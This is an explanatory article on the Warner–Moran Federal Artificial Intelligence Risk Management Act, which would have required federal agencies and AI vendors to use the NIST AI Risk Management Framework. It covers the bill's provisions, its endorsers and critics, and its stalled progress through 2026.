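# The Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, the Warner–Moran bill of 2023

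## Why was a law proposed to make federal agencies use the NIST framework, and who backed it?

The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023* was a bill in the United States Congress to make federal agencies use a common framework for managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for technical standards and guidelines, had published the framework in January 2023. Companies wanting to sell AI to an agency would have had to attest that they met standards consistent with the framework. Jerry Moran, a Republican from Kansas, introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 3205 on November 2, 2023, with Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, as cosponsor. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the same text in the House as H.R. 6936 on January 10, 2024. Neither version became law.

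The sponsors objected that federal agencies were free to ignore the guide to AI risk that Congress had ordered NIST to write, even though companies had started using it. They said little about how demanding the framework is to follow or how much agencies were already required to do, and whether a law was the right remedy depends on both.

### The NIST framework

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 ordered NIST to write the framework. Congress attached that act to the yearly defense bill, which it passed over President Trump's veto on January 1, 2021, as the law firm Wiley recounted in *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*. The provision, now in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, gave NIST two years to work on a "voluntary risk management framework." Congress wanted shared definitions of terms such as fairness, robustness and explainability, methods for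 judging whether a system deserves trust and for reducing its risks, and case studies of the framework in use. It forbade NIST to require any particular product. NIST published the framework on January 26, 2023, after 15 months of work and comments from more than 240 interested parties, according to *US NIST publishes AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

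NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be valid and reliable, meaning that it does its intended job accurately and consistently. It should be safe, and it should also be secure against attack and resilient when something goes wrong. The people behind it should be accountable for it and open about it, and users should be able to understand how it works and why it produced a given result. It should also protect privacy and treat people fairly, with harmful bias kept in check. NIST treats validity and reliability as a precondition, since privacy or good documentation cannot make a system trustworthy if it fails at its job. Some of the characteristics conflict. For instance, stronger privacy protection can make a system less accurate when data are scarce, and NIST leaves each organization to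 make that choice and justify it.

The practical part consists of four functions, which NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose an agency wants software that ranks job applicants. To govern, it adds the software to an inventory of its AI systems and makes senior leaders responsible for the risks. To map, it writes down the software's purpose, its limits and how staff will oversee its rankings. To measure, it tests the software for accuracy and bias under conditions similar to real hiring. To manage, it uses the results to decide whether to go ahead, and gives someone the authority to switch the software off if it departs from its intended use.

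NIST also offers an online playbook that suggests concrete actions under each function and, like the framework, is voluntary. An organization can also write a profile, which adapts the framework to one setting or use. NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples, and the State Department later wrote a profile on human rights, which NIST (2025) lists among its resources.

NIST asks the agency in the example to evaluate the software for bias and document the result, but it sets no numerical limit on how far the rankings may favor one group before the agency must reject the product. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance," which is the amount of risk an organization is willing to bear to achieve its goals. NIST says work on a system should stop while its risks are unacceptable, but the organization decides which risks are unacceptable, within the laws that apply to it. The organization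 may also use only some of the framework's categories. Two agencies could therefore follow the framework in good faith and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

In January 2023, NIST said it had not yet evaluated whether the framework made AI systems more trustworthy, and it listed that work as a future task. It also cautioned that using the framework would not by itself give an organization the right incentives or lines of accountability. Nine months later, Moran and Warner proposed making the framework mandatory across the executive branch, except for national security systems.

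### What agencies already had to do

Agencies already had some rules on AI. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) set nine principles for its use in civilian government, including accuracy, security, traceability and regular monitoring. Each agency had to compile a yearly inventory of its AI uses, leaving out classified and sensitive ones, and compare its existing systems with the principles. If a system fell short, the agency had 120 days to plan how to correct or retire it. The order did not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems, research, or AI inside ordinary products such as word processors. NIST has since stated that it carried the order's principles into its framework, so the two overlap considerably.

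The *AI in Government Act of 2020* became law later the same month. It gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs agencies how to operate, 270 days to send agencies a memorandum on buying and using AI, including best practices against discriminatory outcomes. Each agency would then have 180 days to publish either a compliance plan or a statement that it did not use AI or expect to. The 270 days ran out in September 2021. When Moran introduced his bill more than two years later, OMB had produced only a draft, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill would require federal agencies to use AI risk framework*. The draft accompanied Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed three days before the bill was introduced.

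Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act in December 2022. The act, found in Title 40 of the U.S. Code, made the inventories a legal requirement for five years, except at the Defense Department. It also gave OMB a year to develop an initial means of ensuring that AI contracts protected privacy, civil rights, government data and the security of the systems themselves. Moran introduced S. 3205 seven weeks before that deadline.

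Agencies therefore lacked a shared procedure. The executive order required them to test their AI regularly against the principles, but didn't specify what to test, how to record it or who should see the results. OMB was supposed to supply these details but was late. Moran and Warner described the gap differently. In their announcement, the Office of Sen. Jerry Moran's *Sens. Moran, Warner Introduce Legislation to Establish AI Guidelines for Federal Government* (2023), they correctly pointed out that agencies "are not currently required to use this framework." But they mentioned none of the earlier measures, so a reader who knew only the announcement could have concluded that agencies had no AI duties at all.

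### The sponsors' reasons

In a one-page summary, Sen. Mark Warner's office listed three risks of federal AI use: it could compromise the privacy and security of Americans' data, produce decisions too opaque for anyone to hold the system accountable, and rely on untrue or unverified data that lead to bad outcomes. Each sponsor also had his own preferred reason for the bill.

Moran worried about data privacy and the difficulty of verifying AI-generated data. He argued that guidelines already used in the private sector should also protect the public when government uses AI. Warner, who was concerned about testing, thought an AI system should be fit for its purpose, extensively evaluated, and monitored for as long as it is in use. His position is more demanding because agencies need skilled staff and facilities to meet it. The bill's instructions to NIST on test and evaluation address his concern.

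The House sponsors made their case ten weeks later in *Reps Lieu, Nunn, Beyer and Molinaro Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2024), published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu wanted a coordinated government response and called the framework a starting point for agencies and vendors. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, wanted Americans' data to be kept safe and the government to be open about its use of AI. Marcus Molinaro, a New York Republican, spoke of closing cybersecurity gaps and keeping federal assets secure. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said companies and other organizations might adopt similar standards if agencies put the framework into practice.

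None of the six cited a federal AI system that had failed or harmed anyone. They argued for the law as a precaution, and Moran and Lieu also pointed out that others had taken up the framework. NIST has also said that public and private bodies in the United States and abroad were adopting it. This is weak evidence for a mandate, because adoption suggests that organizations found the framework usable but does not show that it made their systems safer, which NIST had not yet evaluated.

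### The endorsers and their interests

Moran's announcement included seven endorsements, and the House sponsors reprinted all seven, changing little more than the legislators' names. Warner's announcement, *Sens. Warner, Moran Introduce Legislation to Establish AI Guidelines for Federal Government* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2023), included only five, without those from Microsoft and Workday.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argued that agencies use AI for consequential decisions, but that AI is difficult to evaluate and government often lacks people who can do it. He valued the bill because it would add expertise and evaluation capacity along with risk management.

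Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access, wanted technical standards and governance rules to be compatible. It also saw the bill as the next step after Biden's executive order, because a statute would provide the authority to bind software vendors as well as agencies. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, stressed the government's buying power, which it expected to influence the private sector and build trust in AI. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, hoped that as agencies worked through the framework, more people would share knowledge and build the tools needed for risk management.

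The Enterprise Cloud Coalition, an industry group, argued that uniform practice would make government AI more reliable and secure and would strengthen American leadership. Microsoft gave the most reserved statement, which welcomed the use of a widely recognized framework and looked forward to working with the senators but did not call on Congress to pass the bill.

IEEE-USA, the American arm of the engineering society IEEE, said a mandatory framework would protect the public without hurting competitiveness. It praised the framework as "a useful checklist" for agencies, though NIST had written that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist." The difference matters for a mandate because a flexible process leaves much more to an agency's judgment than a checklist, which an inspector can use to verify compliance item by item.

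Several of the endorsers had something to gain. Microsoft, Okta and Workday all sell software to federal agencies. Workday called itself an early adopter of the framework, so it had already borne part of a cost that its competitors would face. R Street, a Washington think tank that favors limited government, judged in *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023/2024* (2024) that vendors would probably have to spend money on new policies and procedures, and that smaller ones might be unable to compete. Such a requirement favors large suppliers that already have those policies and procedures in place.

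Workday also had its reputation to protect. The Record, a news site, reported on a lawsuit by Derek Mobley, who alleges that the company's AI-based hiring software is more likely to reject applicants who are Black, disabled or over 40. Workday calls the suit meritless. Attesting to standards based on the framework could have given the company a federally recognized procedure to cite, though it would not have answered such a claim, since NIST sets no limit for bias.

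IEEE had a plainer interest because it publishes technical standards, and IEEE-USA's endorsement commended requiring agencies to use "standards, like those developed by IEEE." Hugging Face had a less direct stake, and Narayanan, speaking as an academic, had no evident product to sell. The suppliers were backing a requirement whose cost nobody could yet estimate, because NIST had not written the standards to which they would attest. Presumably they expected NIST to write the standards in long consultation with industry, as it had written the framework.

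Workday endorsed the bill in a press release and also listed S. 3205 in its lobbying disclosures, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by WORKDAY, INC*, a compilation of congressional filings. The lobbyists on those filings include Chandler Morse, the vice president who gave the endorsement, and a former member of Warner's staff. The bill also appears under a separate lobbying engagement in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Workday, Inc*. On October 31, two days before Moran introduced the bill, Lannin (2023) presented the company's views on AI and work to a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Josh Lannin*. Microsoft's AI lobbying was far larger. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counts 60 Microsoft lobbyists in 2023, but that figure covers every AI issue, so it does not show how much of their effort, if any, went into this bill.

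No organization seems to have opposed the bill in public. Private opposition would be hard to detect, because lobbyists disclose which bills they work on but need not reveal which side they took. For example, Roskam's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last months of 2025, lists S. 3205 among many AI bills without stating a position, even though the Congress in which Moran introduced it had ended in January 2025. The closest thing to criticism came from R Street, which nonetheless thought the bill could make federal AI safer and more secure. Besides the burden on small vendors, it noted that the text specified no means of enforcement, and it objected to the blanket exemption for national security systems, for which it wanted at least an internal audit.

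## What would the bill have required of agencies and their AI suppliers?

The bill would have made the NIST framework binding through a series of other documents. NIST would write guidelines for agencies, and OMB would order agencies to follow them. The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council (FAR Council), which writes the purchasing rules for most federal agencies, would then add matching contract terms. The bill itself contains few of the practical requirements, so most criticism of it concerns what it left these bodies to decide.

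The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2024* (2024) is identical to the text that the U.S. Congress printed as S. 3205, except for the year in the title. Both versions contain the misprint "people and the plant" in a clause on NIST's advice to agency heads about risks.

The bill defined "agency" as any department, independent establishment, government corporation or other agency of the executive branch. This was broader than Executive Order 13960, which left out defense and intelligence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has noted that the order also left out the Nuclear Regulatory Commission because it is an independent regulator.

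The bill took its definition of AI from the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2022), which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment to meet objectives set by people. A spam filter arguably fits this definition as well as a system for screening visa applicants does. Unlike the executive order, the bill did not exempt AI inside ordinary commercial products. Read literally, it would have stopped an agency from buying an email program with a spam filter until the seller had attested to NIST's standards.

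### What agencies would have had to do

NIST would have had a year to issue its guidelines, in consultation with the Administrator of Federal Procurement Policy, the OMB official responsible for purchasing policy. The guidelines would have explained how to apply the framework when developing, buying and using AI. They would also have specified cybersecurity measures, recommended training for agencies that buy AI, and set out the standards for suppliers.

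NIST would also have set minimum requirements for agencies' profiles. These requirements were the bill's best chance of making agencies act alike despite the framework's flexibility. For instance, NIST could have required a bias test in every profile for a system that affects people's benefits. But the bill did not indicate what the minimum should contain.

OMB would then have had 180 days to issue guidance requiring agencies to build the framework and the guidelines into their risk management. It would also have had to supply a template with recommended procedures. Each agency head would have had to "conform any policy, principle, practice, procedure, or guideline" on AI to the framework and to OMB's guidance. That duty would have covered every stage from design to evaluation, including for tools that an agency had built itself or already used. It might still have changed little, because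 each agency would still have decided how much risk to accept. An agency could have rewritten its policies in the framework's terms without changing its systems.

Under the bill, OMB and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, would also have set up an initiative to recruit experts from several disciplines and provide their help to agencies whose heads requested it. An agency that didn't realize its tests were poor might therefore never have received any help.

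The bill would have given NIST the most work, especially in testing. NIST would have reviewed the voluntary consensus standards for testing AI purchases and brought interested parties together to write more. These are technical standards that the parties agree on among themselves. NIST would then have developed test methods based on them. The methods were due when the standards were complete or "within 1 year, whichever is sooner," but the bill did not specify when that year began. If the parties had not agreed by the end of the year, NIST would have had to base its methods on unfinished standards.

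NIST would also have had to "monitor and review all" testing of AI that agencies were acquiring, and to advise agency heads on the risks. GAO counted 1,241 current and planned AI uses at 20 civilian agencies in fiscal year 2022. Agencies had not bought all of these, but the count left out the Defense Department, and the number of uses was likely to grow. The bill authorized no money. Unless Congress provided funds separately, NIST would probably have reviewed most tests only by reading agencies' own summaries.

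### The timetable

Some deadlines ran from enactment and others from the completion of an earlier step. The table shows the dates that would have applied if the bill had become law on January 1, 2025, and each step had taken all the time allowed.

| Latest date | Duty | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2025 | NIST completes its study of testing standards | 90 days from enactment |
| June 30, 2025 | OMB sets up the expertise initiative | 180 days from enactment |
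| June 30, 2025 | NIST convenes interested parties to develop testing standards | 90 days from the end of the study |
| January 1, 2026 | NIST issues its guidelines, including the supplier standards | 1 year from enactment |
| January 1, 2026 | The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, studies the framework's impact on agencies' use of AI | 1 year from enactment |
| January 1, 2026 | OMB sends Congress its first report on how agencies are following the framework | 1 year from enactment |
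| June 30, 2026 | OMB issues its guidance to agencies | 180 days from NIST's guidelines |
| June 30, 2027 | The FAR Council issues purchasing rules | 1 year from OMB's guidance |

Two published analyses understated this timeline. R Street counted both OMB's 180 days and the FAR Council's year from enactment, so it dated OMB's guidance a year too early and the purchasing rules 18 months too early. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Bills in US Congress Would Require Federal Agencies and Vendors to Implement* (2024) made the same mistake about the purchasing rules and warned that vendors would need to develop compliance policies "rapidly," although they could have had up to two and a half years before the rules arrived.

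The Comptroller General's study and OMB's first report were both due six months before OMB had to tell agencies to use the framework. Unless OMB acted early, both documents could have described only voluntary use. They might have provided a helpful baseline, but the bill ordered no second study to compare with it, and OMB's next report could have come as late as January 2029. A study done after agencies had to follow the framework would have been more useful.

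Delays were also likely, since OMB had been more than two years late with its guidance under the AI in Government Act. According to an update to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by May 2024 OMB had done most of what the act required but had still not given agencies the template for their plans. The Warner–Moran bill would have required another template from OMB, this time with no deadline. If OMB had also been two years late with its guidance under the bill, the purchasing rules would not have been due until mid-2029.

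The FAR Council can be slow too. A 2020 law on the security of internet-connected devices, such as sensors and building controls, also relied on NIST guidelines, OMB policies and purchasing rules. The council took until October 2023 to propose a rule carrying out the law's ban on buying noncompliant devices, according to GAO's *Internet of Things* (2024).

### Buying a fraud-detection tool

Suppose the purchasing rules are in force and a federal benefits agency wants software that flags suspicious claims for fraud review. A company with 30 employees offers a suitable tool.

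Before an agency could buy an AI product, the company selling it would have had to attest that it met NIST's standards. These standards had to be consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and with OMB's Circular A-119, which tells agencies to prefer voluntary consensus standards to ones the government writes for itself. They also had to address risks that could "endanger people and the planet." R Street assumed that this included risks to data privacy and security. Wrongly delaying a disabled person's payments would presumably count too, but NIST would have had to decide. The bill didn't specify whether the company would attest once or separately for each product, and it didn't require anyone to check the attestation.

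The bill would have given agency heads no power to waive the attestation, even in an emergency. The 2020 law on connected devices allowed waivers for national security, research, and devices that an agency had secured by other effective means. It also explicitly covered contract renewals. The Warner–Moran bill referred only to procuring AI, so it was unclear when the supplier of a fraud tool already under contract would have had to attest.

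R Street thought the bill would mark one of the first times the government and its vendors had to use a NIST framework. The government had recently taken a similar approach to software security. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Releases Revised Draft of Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* (2023), NIST published its software security guidance in February 2022. That September, OMB told agencies to get statements from software vendors that they followed secure development practices consistent with the guidance.

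OMB ended that requirement in January 2026. Its director, Vought (2026), called the process "unproven and burdensome" in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* and argued that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. But he gave no figures for the burden, and he let agencies keep using the attestation form. Lipner wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the industry group SAFECode had not found the attestation "especially burdensome" and had worried more that it covered only some of NIST's practices. He thought any organization with a mature security program would almost certainly meet NIST's requirements.

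That would not have reassured the 30-person company, which may have no such program, so R Street's warning about small vendors is plausible. The bill did offer these vendors some help by requiring NIST to develop profiles for small businesses. A good profile could have saved the company from hiring a consultant to interpret the framework. The company would still have had to pay for testing and record-keeping, and the bill did not set lower standards for small firms. The FAR Council might have reduced the burden for low-risk products, since its rules had to provide for "risk-based compliance," but a tool that can delay people's benefits is unlikely to count as low-risk.

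The bill would also have required the Administrator of Federal Procurement Policy to draft contract terms for agencies to use, again with no deadline. One term would have obliged the supplier to take "certain actions that are consistent with the framework." R Street and Mayer Brown both pointed out that the bill did not specify these actions. The framework is so flexible that almost any sensible precaution is consistent with it. The company might have had to test its tool on thousands of past claims, or just to write a description of its limits. Congress could reasonably have left the choice to the Administrator if the bill's wording had narrowed the options more.

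The access term was more concrete and probably more valuable. The supplier would have to provide "appropriate access to data, models, and parameters" so that testers could check whether the tool worked as specified and suited its purpose. For the fraud tool, the data would include the past claims the company used to train it, and the parameters would be the numerical values the model learned from them. Testers could run the model on old claims with known outcomes, count how often it flagged honest people, and check whether it did so more often for some groups than for others.

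The company might object that the parameters are its main trade secret. It might also never have had them, because it built the tool on another firm's model. The bill left NIST to define appropriate access, and did not specify whether the agency, NIST or an outside tester would receive it. Under a narrow definition, the testers might see only the tool's outputs. They could still measure its error rate, but would find it harder to learn why it made mistakes.

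If the tests showed that the tool wrongly flagged older people's claims twice as often as other claims, the bill would not have prevented the agency from buying it. NIST could have recommended against the purchase, but the agency head could have ignored the advice. Laws against discrimination would still have applied, but the bill gave claimants no right to learn that software had flagged them or to challenge the result.

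### Enforcement

The bill made no provision for enforcement, and R Street suggested that the task might fall to the offices that buy AI. Those offices would have had some power over suppliers, because an agency could not buy from a company that refused to attest. A dishonest attestation would have been harder to deal with, since a purchasing officer might not recognize one.

The government could have used the False Claims Act, which lets it recover money from those who knowingly make false claims for payment. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned software vendors in *CISA Releases Draft Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* that incorrect attestations could lead to such cases. The genetic-sequencing company Illumina later agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations under the act, according to HHS OIG's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* (2025).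 The Justice Department alleged, among other things, that the company had falsely represented that its software adhered to cybersecurity standards, including NIST's.

So the lack of an enforcement clause mattered less for suppliers than it first appears. But a false claims case requires a clearly untrue statement. If the NIST standard had only required the maker of the fraud tool to assess it for bias, the company could have done a poor assessment and still truthfully attested to meeting the standard.

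The False Claims Act would not have helped against an agency that neglected its own duties. To identify such agencies, Congress would have relied mainly on OMB's reports on how well agencies were following OMB's own policy. OMB's record on connected devices is discouraging, since GAO found that it had reported agencies' waivers to Congress without verifying the data and that none of the six waivers met the requirements. The bill could have required the Comptroller General to audit a sample of agencies after the purchasing rules took effect, at little extra cost.

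### The exemption for national security systems

NIST's glossary entry *national security system* gives the legal definition of the exempt systems. It covers systems used for intelligence, cryptology related to national security, military command or weapons. It also covers systems that agencies must keep classified and other systems critical to military or intelligence missions. Routine business systems, such as payroll and personnel software, do not count as critical to a mission. The Pentagon would therefore normally have had to apply the framework to software for ranking civilian job applicants, but not to software for choosing targets.

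The bill exempted national security systems only from "this subsection," which contained the NIST guidelines, OMB's guidance, the supplier attestation and the draft contract terms. The purchasing rules and the testing program were in other subsections. If the exemption is read literally, the FAR Council's rules would still have required some compliance with the framework when the Pentagon bought targeting software, and NIST would still have had to review the tests. The exemption was therefore narrower than the "blanket" one R Street objected to, on the grounds that many of these systems handle sensitive or classified information.

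This was probably a drafting mistake, since the sponsors described the exemption in general terms. The Secretary of Defense sits on the FAR Council with the heads of NASA, the General Services Administration and OMB's procurement office, and would presumably have pressed for a full exemption. Congress could have settled the matter by changing "subsection" to "section."

### Leaving the detail to NIST

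Leaving the technical requirements to NIST made sense because agencies use AI for very different tasks. GAO's examples include a NASA tool that helps planetary rovers select scientific specimens, a Commerce Department tool that counts seabirds in drone photographs, and a Homeland Security backpack unit that looks for suspicious activity at the border. No single limit on errors would suit all three. If Congress had written test methods into the law, it would also have had to amend the law whenever the methods improved. The bill avoided this by applying to "any successor document" that replaced the framework and by requiring NIST to keep its methods up to date. R Street thought that requiring an evolving, consensus-based framework could improve cybersecurity at agencies and their vendors.

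R Street also preferred a statute to an executive order because a later administration can rescind an order. The software attestation supports this argument, since Vought ended it with a short memorandum. Under the bill, OMB could not have abolished the AI attestation that way. But the statute would have protected only the duty to attest. A later administration could still have told NIST to replace the framework or weaken the standards.

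Flexibility is easiest to justify for technical questions, such as how to test a fraud tool and how many errors are tolerable. It is much harder to justify for enforcement, because Congress did not need NIST's expertise to decide who should check a supplier's attestation, or whether an agency must publicly justify buying a tool that has failed its tests.

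## What happened to the bill in Congress?

Neither chamber voted on the Warner–Moran bill. Both versions stayed in committee, where members never amended them or voted on sending them to the full chamber, and lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025. By then Lieu had rewritten the bill without the supplier attestation or the FAR Council's purchasing rules. He has since pursued the new version as an amendment to the annual defense bill and as a separate bill.

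### The first attempt

The sponsors hoped to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2024, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers introduce AI risk management bill*. Congress passes an NDAA every year, so members try to add proposals that might never get a vote of their own. Earlier NDAAs had included both the order to write the NIST framework and the Advancing American AI Act.

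Moran introduced the bill too late to amend the Senate's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) on the floor. The Senate had passed the NDAA by 86 votes to 11 in July 2023, shortly after the House passed a different version, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2023). By November, the measure could be added only in the compromise between the two chambers, and it was not. The senators may have tried to add it earlier. The Congressional Record (2023) for July 19 lists one NDAA amendment from Warner and two from Moran, but none that they sponsored together, and it does not give the amendments' subjects.

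The Senate referred S. 3205 to its Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. In January 2024 the House referred its version, H.R. 6936, to the Committee on Oversight and Accountability, which handles federal management and purchasing, and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which oversees NIST.

Reporters thought the bill had prospects. In *US lawmakers seek to regulate AI vendors to the government*, a Reuters story from the day Lieu introduced the House version, Alper called it "modest in scope" but gave it a chance of becoming law because a Senate version existed. Axios also thought a House companion gave the bill momentum, though "in a crowded field of proposals." The bill stalled at the committee stage. Matching texts leave the two chambers fewer differences to settle at the end, but they do little to get a bill onto a committee's agenda.

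### Lieu's rewritten version

In June 2024, Lieu submitted an amendment to the fiscal 2025 NDAA that kept the bill's aim but replaced most of its mechanisms. NIST would write standards for federal AI, and the Secretary of Commerce would make them binding under section 11331 of Title 40 of the U.S. Code. The amendment dropped OMB's guidance to agencies, the supplier attestation and the purchasing rules. It added standards for labeling synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that an algorithm has generated or significantly altered.

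Section 11331 is the legal basis for the Federal Information Processing Standards, which specify, for example, what encryption agencies may use. It offered a shorter process than the 2023 bill's series of documents from NIST, OMB and the FAR Council. Under the section, the Secretary must make minimum security requirements binding, but other standards are binding only as far as the Secretary considers necessary for efficiency or security. A Secretary could therefore have issued a NIST standard on testing for bias without requiring agencies to follow it.

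The amendment then needed approval from the House Rules Committee, which decides what the House may debate. The committee's rule, set out in *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R. 8070)* (2024), let members offer only the amendments that the committee had listed. Members had submitted more than 1,300, according to MeriTalk. *House Rules Committee sends defense policy bill to the floor* (Bertuca, 2024) reported that the committee cleared 350. It is not clear whether Lieu's was among them, and Congress did not enact it.

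Lieu tried again in August 2025 with the nearly identical *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). It would have inserted a section 5304 after section 5303 of the 2020 act that ordered the framework. The House again debated the defense bill under a restrictive rule, described in the House Rules Committee's *House Report 119-255*. Congress cannot have enacted this amendment either, because Lieu's 2026 bill would insert a section 5304 in the same place.

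Both the amendment and the 2026 bill would require NIST's standards to "enable conformity assessment," which means testing, inspecting or certifying a product against them. This would address a weakness of the original bill, because the framework is too flexible to be used that way. If NIST wrote a standard for fraud-detection software, an inspector could check whether a tool met it, and an agency buying the tool would not have to rely on the seller's word. But neither text requires anyone to inspect the tool.

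### The 2026 bills

For part of 2024, Lieu and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led a House task force on AI. Its report at the end of that year found that the NIST framework "is not a standards document" and sets only a theoretical baseline, according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST's AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*. This supports Lieu's decision to have NIST write standards before anything became binding. But the task force recommended that Congress help NIST develop more voluntary guidance for agencies. Lieu had already proposed binding standards that June, so he evidently wanted to go further than the task force did.

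On April 27, 2026, Lieu and Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act. It combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals, many based on the task force's recommendations, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), an announcement from Lieu's office. One of the act's stated goals is "consistent adoption of risk-management frameworks" by federal agencies. This could equally describe Lieu's measure or a milder one, and the announcement mentions neither the NIST framework by name nor any duty to use it. Lieu introduced a separate bill on the subject less than three weeks later, which suggests that the package did not do everything he wanted.

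That separate bill, H.R. 8819, is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026). Lieu introduced it on May 14 with Nunn and Beyer. Molinaro, the fourth House sponsor in 2024, had since lost his seat. A draft dated March 3 has the number H.R. 6936 in its header, but its wording mostly follows the 2025 amendment. The table compares the draft with that amendment and the 2023 bill.

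| | 2023 bill | August 2025 amendment | H.R. 8819 (March 2026 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How rules would reach agencies | OMB guidance | Standards issued by the Commerce Secretary | Standards issued by the Commerce Secretary |
| Deadline for NIST's main guidelines | 1 year | None | None |
| Supplier attestation | Yes | No | No |
| Purchasing rules and contract terms | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinary products with AI inside | Covered | Excluded | Covered |
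| Standards for labeling synthetic content | No | Yes | Yes |
| NIST profiles for small businesses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Study of testing standards | Within 90 days | If Congress provides money | If Congress provides money |
| Reports to Congress | From OMB, on agencies' use of the framework | None | From NIST, on gaps in testing standards |

The draft of the 2026 bill does not order agencies to use the framework, although its official purpose is still to "require Federal agencies to use" it and FedScoop described it that way. Every duty in the draft falls on the director of NIST, who would write the standards, decide when they were ready for widespread use and then submit them to the Secretary of Commerce. The standards would have to be consistent with the framework only "to the extent practicable," a qualification that the 2025 amendment did not have. The draft sets no deadline for deciding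 that the standards are ready, and if the director never did so, no agency would have to change anything.

The testing program could never start, because NIST would have to study existing test standards only if Congress funded the study, and would have to develop new ones only after finishing it. The 2025 amendment had the same condition but gave NIST 90 days after the study to develop the new standards. The 2023 bill set a date for the study whether or not Congress funded it.

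The 2026 draft defines an AI system more broadly than the 2025 amendment, which used the definition in the Advancing American AI Act and so left out common commercial products with AI embedded in them. The draft covers any software or hardware that operates "in whole or in part" using AI, so an email program with a spam filter would count, as it would have under the 2023 bill. The broad definition matters less than it did in that bill, because sellers would not have to attest to anything and NIST could write standards suited to low-risk products.

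Under the new approach, the 30-person maker of a fraud-detection tool would no longer have to attest to anything before a sale, but an agency could still reject its tool for failing a binding standard. The company would also lose the small-business profile that might have helped it prepare. Testers would lose more, because neither later text has an equivalent of the 2023 bill's contract term giving them access to data, models and parameters.

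The House referred H.R. 8819 only to the Science Committee. There is no sign that the committee had taken it up by early December 2026, or that any senator had introduced a companion bill. The bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, when the 119th Congress ends.

Lieu also submitted an amendment to the fiscal 2027 NDAA in June 2026. The House Rules Committee again allowed only listed amendments, and the House probably never voted on this one. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists the amendments and their outcomes, with most in alphabetical order by sponsor. It has no amendment by Lieu between those of Sam Liccardo and Frank Lucas, where one would normally appear.

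### Why the measure stalled

No sponsor or committee chair seems to have publicly explained why the bill got no markup, so the reason has to be inferred from what the committees did instead.

The crowded field, which Axios was right about, explains little without an account of how the committees chose among the bills, though a committee can mark up only so many. The split referral in the House explains little more, because the Senate bill went to only one committee and also stalled. Two committees had to agree to move H.R. 6936, which must have made it harder to pass, and Lieu got H.R. 8819 down to one by removing OMB and the FAR Council. But he does not seem to have regarded multiple referrals as fatal, since his package with Obernolte went to seven committees, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026).

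Executive action may have made the bill look less urgent. Biden's order on AI was already in place when Moran introduced S. 3205, and OMB issued its memorandum on agencies' use of AI in March 2024. A senator could reasonably have waited to see how they worked. But that July the Homeland Security Committee approved another bill on how agencies buy and use AI, the PREPARED for AI Act. It would have required agencies to classify their AI uses by risk and put safety and privacy terms in their contracts. Its lead sponsor was Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the committee.

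The committee that held S. 3205 was willing to legislate on the subject, but it chose its chairman's bill. Neither Moran nor Warner was a member. The Senate Commerce Committee, by comparison, voted on July 31, 2024, to send S. 3312 to the full Senate, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023). That bill's lead sponsors, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, both sat on the committee. Their bill would have required companies to report on high-impact AI systems and to certify the riskiest ones, much more than Moran and Warner asked of anyone outside government. In the Senate, having a sponsor on the committee seems to have mattered more than having a modest scope.

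The House Science Committee more clearly preferred bills without mandates. It approved nine AI bills in September 2024, and its Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, praised them in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup* because they "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements." H.R. 6936 was not among them, but another of Lieu's bills was. He and Obernolte, a Republican, had proposed a center to research AI's robustness, resilience and safety, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*. Lieu could evidently get a bill through this committee when a Republican co-led it and it imposed no duties on those using AI.

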